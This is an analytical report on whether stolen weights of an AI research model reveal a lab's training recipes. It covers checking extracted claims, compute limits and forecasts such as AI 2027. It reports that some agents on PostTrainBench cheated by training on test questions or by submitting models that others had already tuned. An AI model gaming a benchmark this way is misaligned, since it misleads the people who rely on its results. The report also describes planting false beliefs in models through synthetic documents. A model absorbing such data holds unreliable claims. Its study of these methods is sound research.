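The old odds are 1 to 4 and the check multiplies them by 4, so the new odds are even, or 50%. A second independent check multiplies them by 4 again, which gives 80%. It may be easier to picture 1,000 such claims, of which 200 are true:

| Stage | True claims left | False claims left | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any check | 200 | 800 | 20% |
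| After one check | 160 | 160 | 50% |
| After a second, independent check | 128 | 32 | 80% |
| After a second check that passes half of the remaining false claims | 128 | 80 | 62% |
| After a second check that passes 80% of the remaining false claims | 128 | 128 | 50% |

The last two rows show what happens when the checks aren't independent. Whatever let a false claim pass the first check, such as the model repeating the same error every time, may also help it pass the second. In the last row, the second check adds nothing. Tan and colleagues found that all four kinds of detection they tested got worse on repeated errors, so a thief who combined them as if they were independent would be overconfident.

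The result also depends on how many of the claims were true to begin with. If only 5% were, two independent checks would raise the figure to 46%. The recipe also has several parts, any of which could be wrong. If the thief were 80% sure of each of three parts (the amount of code, when to raise it and how the learning rate should fall), and these were independent, the chance that all three were right would be about 51%.

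### Testing the recipe

The thief could train a small model with the recipe to see whether it works. This wouldn't show whether the stolen model had recalled the recipe or invented it, but a thief who only wants better models may not care. The difference matters more to a spy who wants to know what the developer is doing.

As a rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight per token. Training a model with 1 billion weights on 20 billion tokens therefore takes about 83 hours on one processor performing 400 trillion useful operations a second. At $2 an hour, that costs about $170. A model with 100 billion weights trained on 20 trillion tokens needs 100,000 times as much computing, which would cost about $17 million. Today's largest runs are even bigger.

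Small runs work well for showing whether a setting makes a large difference. In the loss curve fitted earlier to the invented logs, the loss is 0.031 higher with 20% code than with 45%. If identical runs typically differ by about 0.003, one run of each would probably be enough to show the difference. Using 40% instead of 45% raises the loss by only about 0.001, and detecting that with reasonable confidence would take around 46 runs of each, or $15,000 in total. The thief might not bother, since a setting that is hard to tell from the best one is nearly as good, at least for models that small.

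Other claims are much harder to test with little compute. Some training runs become unstable only when the model is very large, and a reward design may fail only once the model is capable enough to exploit it. The size of a benefit can also change; for example, Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage grew with scale. A short trial of the higher learning rate tried for OLMo 2 could have misled, because only the whole run could show that the gain and the harm cancelled out.

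A failed trial doesn't prove that the model invented the recipe either, because the thief's data would differ from the company's.

A mistake in the recipe costs more the earlier it takes effect in training. If the thief saved a copy at the 90% mark of the $17 million run, repeating the last tenth with a different share of code in the training data would cost about $1.7 million. A bad choice of architecture could waste the whole $17 million and the weeks or months the run took. A thief would therefore have good reason to run small tests first, and the stolen model might be useful mainly for narrowing down what to test.

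### False recipes planted on purpose

A developer could deliberately add false recipes to the training data. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) show in *Believe It or Not* how well this can work with other kinds of false information. They trained a Llama model with 70 billion weights on 40,000 AI-written documents consistent with a false claim, mixed with the same amount of ordinary web text. One claim was that people normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F.

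The model then used the false temperature when it wrote software for an oven. Most of the false claims persisted when the researchers warned the model that its training had included something false, or had another model argue against the claims. Letting a Qwen model reason for longer made little difference. Obviously false claims, such as a wrong law of gravity, held up less well.

Slocum and colleagues also trained classifiers on a smaller model's activations to tell planted falsehoods from true statements. The classifiers caught most of the falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones. This may be partly because the team had chosen surprising real events, so even the model without the planted falsehoods rated the false versions as more likely. That explanation wouldn't reassure a thief, because a false figure for the share of code in a recipe would be plausible too.

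Planting false claims may not take much training. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) describes teaching a Qwen model six false facts, using documents that included 10,000 synthetic ones. The effect levelled off after about a third of the training.

These false recipes would undermine most of the thief's checks. The stolen model could state them consistently and confidently, and a model without the private training wouldn't produce them. Suppose the company planted 128 false recipes that passed both checks in the table. The thief would then have 128 true claims and 160 false ones, so the share of true claims would fall from 80% to 44%. A thief who didn't know about the planting would still think it was 80%. Experiments would expose some of the fakes, but the company could choose ones that fail only at large scale. Even a rumour of planted recipes might make a thief trust the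 model's claims less and test more of them.

Planting false recipes in a model could also mislead the company's own researchers. A model that puts a false temperature into oven software could put a false share of code in the training data into a real training plan. The company would have to keep a list of the false recipes, warn the right people and check the model's plans against the list. Anyone who stole the list could identify the false recipes. Planting them only on subjects that the staff never ask about would be safer, but a thief might not ask about those subjects either.

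Planted recipes would also have to compete with the real ones. Slocum and colleagues cite research suggesting that when training data conflicts, models favor claims that appear more often or whose sources look more trustworthy. If the real recipe appeared in hundreds of documents, the company might need many false ones to outweigh it, which would make its own researchers more likely to get the wrong answer.

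### What the developer can measure

A developer testing how much its model gives away also has to tell real recipes from invented ones, but it has the true answers. It can ask the model about 200 real recipes and count how many replies are right. It can then run the same checks a thief would and measure what share of true and false answers pass, instead of assuming 80% and 20% respectively. It can also count how often two checks miss the same errors.

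The false answers in such a test should be the model's own mistakes, because false answers written by staff might be much easier to detect. The developer also has the base model from before the private training, and can leave some recipes out of the training data to see how often the model guesses them anyway.

A low score would be weaker evidence than a high one, because it would show only that the developer's own questions failed to get the recipes out. A thief with a copy of the weights could spend months trying other questions.

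## Would the thief get a working copy of the lab's research capacity?

A thief could have the stolen model plan and run training instead of asking it for recipes. If the model did this well, the thief would gain research capacity, meaning the ability to keep producing new results, and might not care whether the model could describe earlier ones.

A model can contain its developer's recipes without having research capacity, or have research capacity without the recipes. One model might reproduce the memo's 45% figure but be no help when the thief's code data is worse than the company's. Another might contain nothing from the memo but run five small trials on the thief's data and find that 35% works best there. Research capacity can also supply new recipes as the field moves on and the old ones lose their value.

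### Using a recipe without stating it

Suppose the thief asks the stolen model for a configuration file for a run of 2 million steps, twice as long as the company's. The model writes one that starts a new data stage at step 1,800,000, sets the share of code to 0.45 and lowers the learning rate to zero over the last 200,000 steps. If no training document covers a run of that length, the model is applying the recipe rather than copying a file, even though its output doesn't mention a recipe.

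The thief can do this without knowing the project's internal name, or even that the company treats the timing of code data as a secret. A real configuration file also has dozens of other settings, so the thief would get the company's usual choices for all of them, including ones nobody thought important enough to write up.

The drawback is that the thief can't easily tell a hard-won choice from a bad habit, because both are just numbers in a file.

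### Can a model learn which ideas will work?

Much of a researcher's skill is in choosing what to try. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, tested whether a model could learn this skill. They took pairs of competing ideas from conference papers, such as two ways of getting past a model's safeguards, and recorded which one scored better on most benchmarks. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs and tested it on 1,585 others, each with at least one idea published after the model's training data ended. A search agent also gave the model summaries of relevant earlier papers.

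GPT-4.1 picked the winning idea about 52% of the time before fine-tuning and 77% afterwards. Wen and colleagues asked each question twice, with the ideas in a different order, and counted inconsistent answers as wrong, so part of the gain may come from more consistent answers rather than better judgement. The older GPT-3.5 improved only from 45% to 54% after training on the same pairs. The researchers suspect that GPT-4.1 did better because it reasoned better and knew more about recent AI research.

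The training examples named the winner without giving reasons. When the team instead trained GPT-4.1 to write out its reasoning first, using reasoning it had generated itself, it scored only 48%. So the successful version was useful for predicting which ideas work but could not explain its predictions.

Two smaller tests are less conclusive. On 45 pairs about language models, the system picked 29 winners and a majority vote of five experts picked 22. On 33 pairs involving unpublished ideas, which no model could have read about, the system got 21 right. Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time. But researchers had spent an average of 103 hours carrying out each of these ideas, so even a slight edge in choosing between them could save a lot of work.

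*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) reports a similar result with a much smaller model. The team built 11,488 pairs of research ideas from public leaderboards and fine-tuned a model with 8 billion weights, which then picked the winner 77.1% of the time, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5 without this training. The ideas in the main test came from the same years as the training ideas, so it was a weaker check on predicting future results than Wen and colleagues' test. Another version of the small model learned to give reasons and scored 71.35%, so a model can explain this kind of judgement, though the explanation may not be what produced the choice.

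Both teams used published work, whereas a company's records would also contain the failures that papers leave out. The invented company's 400 logs alone would make 79,800 pairs of runs, although the pairs would contain no more information than the 400 results themselves. A thief could ask a model trained on such records to rank a hundred possible changes to a training run.

### Agents that train other models

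*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) measures whether AI agents can do post-training by themselves. An agent gets one of four small base models, one of seven target tests and ten hours on a single high-end processor. It must find or write training data, choose a training method, run it and hand over an improved model. The score is a weighted average of the improved models' results on the target tests.

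The best agent in the original study scored 23.2%, while the versions that the base models' own developers had post-trained scored 51.1%. Clark points out in *ImportAI 449* that scores had risen quickly, from 9.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 to 23.2% about six months later.

Some agents cheated, for example by training on the test questions or by submitting a model that someone else had already tuned. More capable agents seemed better at finding such shortcuts. A thief could run into the same problem and spend weeks of computing on an improvement that turned out to be fake.

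The closest published experiment to training on a lab's working records used the same benchmark. Gao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo*, built 281 practice tasks from published datasets and had leading models work on them for up to five hours at a time. They kept 324 good sessions and fine-tuned two open Qwen models on the recordings. These are some of the scores on PostTrainBench:

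| Who did the post-training | Score |
|---|---|
| Nobody (the base models as supplied) | 7.5% |
| Qwen3.6, 35 billion weights | 13.1% |
| The same model after training on 324 sessions | 30.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 33.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 36.4% |
| The base models' own developers | 51.1% |

The figure for Claude comes from the benchmark's official results, and Gao and colleagues measured the other agents themselves on a less powerful processor.

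The fine-tuned model mostly learned practical habits. It set the marker that ends a model's output, which other agents often omitted. It updated all the weights, whereas others trained small adapters on a few hundred examples, and it looked at the questions a model had got wrong before changing the data. Before fine-tuning, the Qwen model completed at least one training run in 15 of the 28 combinations of base model and test, and afterwards it did so in all 28.

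Gao and colleagues left the summaries of the agents' reasoning out of the training text, so the model learned largely from what the agents did and what happened next. That supports the idea that working records can carry know-how that nobody has written down as explicit rules. However, the records came from AI agents working on public tasks, not from a company's researchers. The team also published the data, so a thief could get this particular skill for free.

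### Tests built from a lab's own research

Developers have begun to test models on problems from their own research. For one such test, described in the system card (safety report) for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI collected 41 real bugs from its internal research experiments, each of which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Astra scored 78.05%, equivalent to fixing 32 of them. That is below the level OpenAI uses as a sign of "High" capability for AI self-improvement.

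In another test in the system card, a model has to speed up the training of a small language model on one processor. The score is the share of training time saved, and the best human solution scores 72.38%. Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI cautions that success on such a small setup doesn't show that a model could design and operate a frontier pretraining run.

OpenAI has since given a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, the High rating for self-improvement, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5, an earlier model, was "not close to substituting" for the company's research scientists and engineers.

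These results are direct evidence that leading models can do useful work on a company's private research problems, but they don't show that training on that research helped. OpenAI compares Astra with another general model and doesn't say that it trained either on its research. A model that can search the codebase may find a bug through general skill.

If a company trained a model on its records, old bugs would be a poor test of the model's research capacity, because the records might include the fixes and the model could score well by remembering them. The company would instead need bugs that its researchers found after collecting the training data. It could give these to the research model and to its base model, with the same tools, and compare the scores. No developer seems to have published this comparison.

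Among the nearest substitutes, Mule and colleagues' small model beat GPT-5 by 16 percentage points, Gao and colleagues' training added 17, and Wen and colleagues' added 25. But all three teams trained for the kind of task they tested, so training on a company's mixed records would probably add less on any one task. General models also catch up quickly. On PostTrainBench, the leading general agents gained roughly 17 points between September 2025 and the summer of 2026. A thief who stole a research model for this sort of skill might gain less than a year's advantage.

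Private training could help much more with work that depends on a company's own conventions. For example, it taught Nvidia's chip-design models to write scripts for an in-house tool that GPT-4 couldn't use at all. That skill is very useful to Nvidia's staff, but a thief who doesn't have the tool gains nothing from it.

### Would working records capture tacit knowledge?

Tacit knowledge is skill that people use but can't fully put into words. Attempts to copy a technology from documents have often failed because the people copying it lacked this knowledge.

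In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins studied several British laboratories that were trying to build a TEA laser, a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure. None managed it from published descriptions alone. The ones that succeeded had been in touch with people who already had a working laser. Neither side knew to mention some of the important details. For instance, the electrical lead from a capacitor had to be short, and visitors who copied the layout of a working laser could get this right without realising that it mattered.

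Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi made a related argument about nuclear weapons in 1995, after interviewing American designers. The designers' computer programs only approximated an explosion, and learning when to trust the results took years of work alongside experienced colleagues. MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that if people stopped designing weapons for long enough, this judgement could die out, and anyone who wanted the weapons again would have to reinvent part of what the documents left out.

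A model trained on daily working records might capture more of this knowledge than documents do, because a command history includes everything an engineer typed, not just what they thought was important enough to put in a memo. Suppose that engineers at the invented company always run a script to remove duplicate files before they raise the share of code, because the person who trained them did. As with the short lead, nobody knows that the recipe fails without this step, and no memo mentions it. But the step appears in thousands of command histories, so a model that had learned from them would probably run the script too.

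AI research also leaves a fuller record than laser building, because nearly all of it happens on computers and little depends on how someone handles equipment.

The record still leaves out the reasoning behind some decisions. When a researcher looks at a loss curve, decides that nothing is wrong and carries on, the log shows only that the run continued. When a senior colleague talks someone out of an experiment over lunch, nothing is logged. A model can learn from such decisions only if they leave a pattern in what people did next.

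Working records are also full of mistakes. Gao and colleagues tested how much their selection of sessions mattered, using a shorter version of the benchmark with its own scoring. A model trained on sessions chosen for good working habits scored 30.7, and one trained on sessions chosen for good results scored 26.1. A model trained on sessions that met both criteria scored 53.3. A company that trained on everything its staff and agents had done, with little filtering, might get a model that imitated their mistakes as well as their good work.

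Gao and colleagues say the fine-tuned model also never learned to use a bigger model as a teacher, because none of its training sessions included this method. The method often produced the largest gains on one of the seven tests. A model trained on a company's records might likewise fail to think of a promising approach that the company's researchers had never tried.

### What the thief would still lack

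Some of a lab's research ability comes from things outside the weight file, such as its processors, datasets, private software libraries and staff.

The software around the model is the easiest part to replace. A research model might call functions that exist only in the company's libraries, or rely on tools that the thief's computers don't have. Gao and colleagues had a mild version of this problem with recordings made in OpenAI's Codex. They converted some of its special commands into standard ones and excluded others from training, because their models couldn't use them. A thief would have to do similar work without seeing the original software, though the stolen model could write much of the replacement.

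A thief's replacement software may not work as well as the lab's. In Wen and colleagues' study, GPT-4.1 without fine-tuning scored 42% on its own and 53% with an agent that found and summarised whole papers. When the agent used only the papers' abstracts, the score fell to 39%, below what the model scored alone. The weights were the same each time, so the differences came from the design of the search software.

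Some skills depend on particular equipment. Another of OpenAI's tests measures how well models write low-level programs for the company's own hardware. A thief with different processors could use only the general part of that skill.

Data is harder to replace than software. The thief could have the model build a substitute for the company's code collection, but this would take a lot of computing, and the substitute might not match the original.

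The thief also wouldn't get the people who direct the work. OpenAI said its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in mid-August (Fortune, 2026). By its own definition, the company had built an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. It hopes by March 2028 to have a system that sets its own research questions. Until such a system exists, people have to choose the questions, and a thief with a weak research team may choose badly.

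The lab also keeps working after the theft. It may have dozens of experiments running that day, and their results will never reach the stolen copy. The designers MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed kept their judgement up to date by doing more design work. A stolen model would need new results too, and the thief would have to produce them.

### How far compute limits the thief

A simple model shows how much the processors matter. Let L be the amount of research labour, from people and AI agents together, and let C be the computing power available for experiments. Suppose

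rate of progress = √(L × C)

and measure both as a fraction of the lab's. A thief with as much labour as the lab but a tenth of its compute moves at √(1 × 0.1), or 32% of the lab's speed. The thief needs a little over three years to make the progress that the lab makes in one.

But AI agents also need compute. If agents do all the labour, a thief with a tenth of the compute can run only about a tenth as many, so L also falls to 0.1. The speed is then √(0.1 × 0.1), or 10%.

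A thief with a large human staff would fall in between. At OpenAI's ratio, the lab has 4.1 workdays of labour for every human workday. A thief with equally many researchers but a tenth as many agents has 1.31, or 32% of the lab's labour. Its speed would then be √(0.32 × 0.1), or 18% of the lab's. This estimate treats a day of an agent's work as equal to a day of a researcher's, which may be far from true.

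On these assumptions, a theft closes the gap only temporarily. A thief who is level with the lab on the day of the theft would be about eight months behind a year later when working at 32% of the lab's speed, and nearly eleven months behind at 10%.

The square root is only a convenient guess. It assumes that more labour can partly make up for less compute, and economists disagree about how far this is true. They measure it with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is 0, the two inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like drivers and lorries. When σ is very large, either can replace the other. A standard formula covers the whole range:

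rate of progress = (½L^ρ + ½C^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

At σ = 1, this becomes the square root above. The table shows what it gives for an invented thief with a tenth of the lab's compute, whose labour rises from half the lab's to all of it because of the stolen model:

| How well labour replaces compute | Speed before the theft | Speed after the theft |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all (σ = 0) | 10% | 10% |
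| Poorly (σ = 0.5) | 17% | 18% |
| Partly (σ = 1) | 22% | 32% |
| Well (σ = 2) | 26% | 43% |
| Perfectly (σ → ∞) | 30% | 55% |

If labour cannot replace compute at all (σ = 0), the extra labour does not help this thief, who already had more researchers than its processors could support. If labour is a good substitute, the stolen model nearly doubles the thief's research speed. A thief with plenty of processors and few good researchers could gain a great deal even at σ = 0.

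Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, from AI companies' spending. Their main model finds that the two are strong substitutes, but σ is close to 0 in an alternative model that allows for the growing size of the experiments frontier research needs. They warn that their data on research compute and wages are limited, and they plan randomised trials to improve the estimate.

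The results differ because they rest on different definitions of an experiment. Suppose a lab has enough compute for 100 trial runs, and the size of its largest models then grows tenfold. The lab can still run 100 trials if small ones remain informative, but only ten if trials have to grow in step with the largest models. Clever researchers can't do much to raise that lower number.

Papers from 2026 haven't settled this question. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats labour, experimental compute, the compute that runs the agents, training compute and data as five separate potential bottlenecks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves out experimental compute and looks at when AI labour can replace human labour. In its model, better technology gets more research out of each unit of compute and shrinks the share of tasks that only people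 can do. A stolen model would bring both benefits, but the tasks that still need people would slow the thief as much as they slow the lab, or more if the thief's researchers were less skilled.

The same paper accounts for duplicated work between parallel research efforts, which would help a smaller rival. If progress rises with the 0.7th power of research effort (an invented value), a thief with a tenth of the lab's effort progresses at 20% of the lab's speed instead of 10%, because less of its work is duplicated. But if each improvement makes the next one come sooner, the lab speeds up more than the thief does, and the gap grows faster than in the simple calculation.

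The answer also depends on the kind of research. Each PostTrainBench task uses one processor for ten hours, so a thief could run thousands of such projects on a modest cluster. Fixing bugs and cleaning data can also take little compute. For this work, calling the stolen model a "portable copy of a lab" would be a mild exaggeration, at least until its knowledge went out of date. The description would be quite wrong for pretraining, where a design's faults may appear only at full scale. For that work, the thief would have something more like a copy of the lab's assistants as of their last training update, without the data and equipment they had learned to use. A government or large company with its own frontier-scale cluster could get much closer to a real copy of the lab, but would still have to find people to direct it.

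## How do published forecasts treat the theft of research agents?

Published forecasts mostly assume that a thief who takes a research agent's weights gains research speed. They treat the developer's recipes as something separate that spies have to get by other means. None of these forecasts draws on a test of what a research model's weights contain. They show what some well-informed people expect, and their numbers are guesses.

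A widely read 2024 essay series by a former OpenAI researcher already made this distinction between weights and algorithmic secrets. He estimated that algorithmic progress improves efficiency by about half an order of magnitude a year, a factor of about 3.2. Two years' worth of secrets would then be worth ten times as much computing power, and four years' worth a hundred times. He expected American labs to be years ahead if they kept their secrets. He also guessed that US export controls on chips raise Chinese labs' computing costs about threefold, so one year's worth of leaked secrets would roughly offset the controls.

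The same author thought that stealing GPT-4 without its recipe would do little for China. He was much more worried about the theft of an automated AI researcher's weights, because even a country that was far behind could use them to automate its own research, and the American lead would vanish. His argument depends on the research the stolen model could do, not on whether it had learned anything about its developer's methods, though a lab would have most reason to train this kind of model on its own research.

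### The theft in AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland et al., 2025) is a month-by month story about two fictional companies, OpenBrain in the United States and DeepCent in China. Kokotajlo and colleagues drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They say the story is much better grounded up to the end of 2026 than afterwards, and the theft happens in February 2027.

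The forecasts use a progress multiplier to measure how much AI speeds up algorithmic progress. A multiplier of 1.5 means a company makes as much algorithmic progress in one week with AI as it would in 1.5 weeks without it. The multiplier accounts for time spent waiting for experiments, but excludes gains from bigger computers.

| Date in the story | OpenBrain's multiplier | China's position |
|---|---|---|
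| Early 2026 | 1.5, with Agent-1 | Could gain nearly 50% in research speed by stealing Agent-1 |
| Mid-2026 | | About six months behind, with spies taking algorithmic secrets |
| January 2027 | 3, with Agent-2 | Preparing to steal the weights |
| March 2027 | 4, with Agent-3 | Getting the stolen Agent-2 to run efficiently |
| August 2027 | 25 | Multiplier of 10, about two months behind |

In the forecast, Agent-1 makes OpenBrain's research 50% faster, and China would get nearly the same increase by stealing it. But China's leaders think they may get only one chance to steal a model's weights, so they wait for a better model instead of taking Agent-1.

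In AI 2027, China steals Agent-2 from the fictional company OpenBrain with an insider's help. Agent-2 is almost as good as the best human experts at designing and carrying out experiments, and as good as a 25th-percentile OpenBrain scientist at choosing what to study. OpenBrain trains it continuously, updating its weights every day on data that the previous day's version produced.

Kokotajlo and colleagues suppose that by the time China steals the weights, its intelligence services have been inside OpenBrain for years, have probably kept up with its algorithmic secrets and have sometimes stolen code. China therefore takes the weights mainly to speed up its research. In the same scenario, Russian spies also steal secrets from American AI companies, but Russia has no major AI project that could use them. Russia tries to steal Agent-2 too, but fails.

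By August 2027 in this story, DeepCent is using Agent-2 and has trained it further, but the company still progresses at only half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it has less computing power. A human spy is still sending DeepCent the newest designs, including Agent-3's design and plans for Agent-4. So even after having the stolen model for six months, the country still relies on a person for recent recipes.

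Although OpenBrain's lead over China shrinks from six months to two, China ends up further behind in research, so the theft is less successful than it looks. The six-month lead, at a multiplier of 1.5 to 2, represented 9 to 12 months of progress at the old human pace. OpenBrain's multiplier rises from 10 in June to 25 in August, so the two-month lead represents 20 to 50 months of progress at that pace.

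### Separate security levels for weights and secrets

A companion paper, *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), separates the two kinds of theft more formally by giving companies one security level for their weights and another for their algorithmic secrets. The levels come from RAND, which defined five according to the strongest attacker a company could resist, from amateurs at level 1 to top-priority operations by the most capable states at level 5.

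A company reaches a security level for weights if it has a 95% chance of stopping that level's attacker from stealing a frontier model within two months. For secrets, Dean imagines ranking everything the company learned in the past month by usefulness and keeping the top 10 kilobytes of text or code. The company needs a 95% chance of losing no more than 1 kilobyte of those 10.

Ten kilobytes is roughly 1,700 words of English. The invented recipe for late-stage code is 122 characters long, so about eight such recipes would fit in 1 kilobyte and about 80 in 10. The definition assumes that most of what a spy would want from a month of research fits on a few pages.

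Dean compares 1 kilobyte of secrets with 2 terabytes of weights. He puts the difference at around a million times, but it is actually 2 billion times, which strengthens his conclusion that secrets are much harder to protect than weights. He estimates that about 1,000 employees at a leading company have fairly broad access to the secrets and could probably reproduce them from memory. He expects this number to reach 2,000 in 2026, then fall to 200 and later 100 during 2027 as the company restricts access. Even among 200 closely watched employees, he thinks there would probably be at least one spy or person acting under coercion.

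### Could Agent-2 hold those kilobytes?

*AI 2027* describes the theft of Agent-2 without considering whether the model might have learned OpenBrain's secrets during its daily training. Dean's security levels likewise treat weights and secrets as separate targets. The stolen file, at about 3 terabytes, would be large enough to contain those secrets.

It is less clear whether the training data would contain the secrets. OpenBrain trains Agent-2 on synthetic data and recordings of people solving long tasks. It also uses reinforcement learning on a growing set of games, coding challenges and research tasks. If some of this material came from agents working on OpenBrain's real experiments, training on it could put the company's methods into the weights. If the research tasks were only practice problems, Agent-2 might be an excellent researcher and still know little about how OpenBrain had made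 it.

In a later scene, set in June 2027, human researchers suggest ideas and the AIs reply that they tested them in depth three weeks earlier and found them unpromising. The AIs could know this from their weights, but they could also have looked it up. Agent-3 also has long-term memory banks, some of which all of a company's agents may share, and a copy of the weights wouldn't include them.

Dean's one-month window also affects how much the recipes would be worth. Suppose the copy of Agent-2 that China takes in February contains most of January's 10 kilobytes. By the end of March, nothing in it would count as the latest month's information. A spy who stayed in place until August could deliver about six new batches. But the weights might also hold years of older findings, along with failed experiments and ordinary settings that would never make the top 10 kilobytes. Those have no value under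 the definition, but they could save a rival a lot of work.

### Would China steal a second time?

In an online discussion of the scenario, one commenter thought it naive to assume that China could steal the weights only once or twice. A member of the scenario's team replied that the theft of Agent-3 or Agent-4 was also very plausible, and that leaving it out had been a close decision. The team had reasoned that OpenBrain and the US government could quickly make another theft slower and more expensive, and that with China only two or three months behind, a newer model wouldn't be worth the extra cost.

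A reader who commented on the draft said a rival could also use distillation, training its own model on the answers of OpenBrain's model, to copy what that model had learned through reinforcement learning. He thought including this route would moderately change the security forecast.

One participant now thinks repeat theft is more likely than the story assumes. He expects China would have stolen the post-training of Agent-3 or Agent-4, and probably the full weights. The story relies on limiting how much data can leave OpenBrain's datacentres. He has become less optimistic about this because developers are moving towards smaller models with more reinforcement learning, and because thieves might be able to compress a model further than he had thought.

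The participants were weighing the downsides of another theft against the value of a better model. If newer models also contained newer recipes, they would be worth more, but not much more while China still had a spy sending it designs. The US government catches the last spy in August 2027. After that, a stolen model might be China's best source of OpenBrain's recent methods, which would make the case for a second theft considerably stronger than the discussion suggests.

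### The forecasts at the end of 2026

For much of 2026, AI progress was slower than in the AI 2027 scenario. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that progress on quantitative measures was at about 65% of the predicted pace, and they raised the estimate to about 75% in July.

Their forecast changed sharply in November, mostly because of a report by METR. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news article, METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. METR estimated that Anthropic's model scores on a combined set of tests had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about how hard the tests were. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026.

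Eighty per cent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone would speed up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, reach the same figure and calculate that it is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. They now think superhuman AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They count AI researchers as superhuman if a company would rather rely on them alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Less than three months earlier, the forecaster among them with the shortest timeline had given such AI a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

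Lifland and colleagues write that if a lab trains such a model soon, China will "probably" be able to steal the training recipe and "maybe even" the weights. So 19 months after *AI 2027*, members of its team still list the recipe and the weights separately and think the recipe is easier to steal.

Others think the November update went too far. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that more computing power for experiments is a likely cause of Anthropic's acceleration. A thief who took the weights wouldn't get that computing power, so if Tadepalli is right, the model would speed up anyone else's research less than Anthropic's acceleration suggests.

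In a December post, *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*, Harjas (2026) repeats the worry from the 2024 essays. He argues that the theft of a superhuman automated researcher would erase the American lead just when the labs needed that lead in order to slow down and work on safety. As in the earlier essays, the model is valuable for the research it can do.

### Comparing the story with events so far

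The fictional theft is still two months away, but some earlier parts of the story have held up reasonably well. In the story, China is about six months behind in mid-2026, and Mahmood told a US congressional committee in April that the usual estimate was about seven months. That same month, the White House accused Beijing of stealing know-how from American AI labs on an "industrial scale", according to The Spectator Australia's *China’s theft of American AI tech is becoming more brazen* (2026). The accusation isn't proof, but it is consistent with the story, in which spies constantly take secrets during this period.

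There is better evidence that outsiders can reach the places where labs keep their secrets. Dean had named the messaging service Slack as a possible source of leaks. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #192* that security testers got into Anthropic's Slack in October 2026 through weaknesses in other companies' software. Harjas describes how the security startup Hacktron broke into OpenAI in July and took over two employee accounts. These intruders were testing the companies' defences, and neither report mentions stolen weights. But both cases support the assumption that a spy could get a lab's recipes without accessing its models.

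Distillation has played a larger part in real events than in the story. Just Security describes disclosures from February 2026 that documented distillation on an industrial scale. CNAS (2026), a US think tank, points out that it bypasses the defences labs have built for their weights. A rival has to collect a model's answers to distil it, so distillation is a much smaller threat to recipes held by a model that only the lab's own staff can use.

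### If the recipes did come with the weights

In the scenario of *AI 2027*, China would learn little from the stolen model at first, because its spies already have the main secrets. But those secrets would make it unusually good at extracting more. Earlier experiments showed how much a thief needs some true private facts, both to retrain a model that hides its knowledge and to check its answers. After years of spying, China would have plenty of these facts. It could test which kinds of question bring out recipes it already knows, then use those kinds of question to look for recipes its spies had missed.

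A rival with ample computing power but no spies would have much more to gain. Suppose it is six months behind OpenBrain in February 2027, entirely because it lacks know-how. At OpenBrain's multiplier of 1.5 to 2, that gap equals 9 to 12 months of ordinary algorithmic progress. If a stolen Agent-2 tripled the rival's speed, it could rediscover what it was missing in 3 to 4 months. Extracting every missing recipe from the weights would save all of that time, while extracting a tenth of them would save only 9 to 12 days. Russia would gain hardly anything in either case, since it would still have no project that could use the recipes.

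For the lab, the effect on security depends on how well it protects its secrets elsewhere. In an invented example, a state has a 40% chance of stealing the weights, and anyone who does has a 50% chance of getting the important recipes out of them. If the two kinds of theft are independent,

chance of losing the recipes = 1 − (1 − chance of direct theft) × (1 − 0.4 × 0.5)

At a lab where direct theft has a 70% chance of success, the total chance rises only to 76%, but at a lab that has cut the chance of direct theft to 10%, the total rises to 28%. The possibility therefore matters most to a lab that has already protected its documents and vetted its staff.

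If a model's weights carry its developer's research recipes, that would also change which protections a lab needs first. The 2024 essays advise securing algorithmic secrets years before weights need the same protection, because the secrets are already valuable, while the weights will matter later. A lab that trains a model on its research notes would have to protect the weights as strictly as the notes from the first day of training, even if the model was still mediocre at research.

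## Are research weights worth more to a spy than ordinary frontier weights?

Research weights are probably worth more to a spy than ordinary frontier weights, but perhaps not by much. The spy may already know many of the recipes they contain, and others will soon be out of date.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues at RAND compare what a thief gains from stealing weights and from stealing algorithmic insights. The thief can run or fine-tune stolen weights at once, without doing any research. An insight is not useful by itself, but the thief can apply it to successive generations of models. The researchers think being reusable makes some insights more valuable, in some respects, than any single model.

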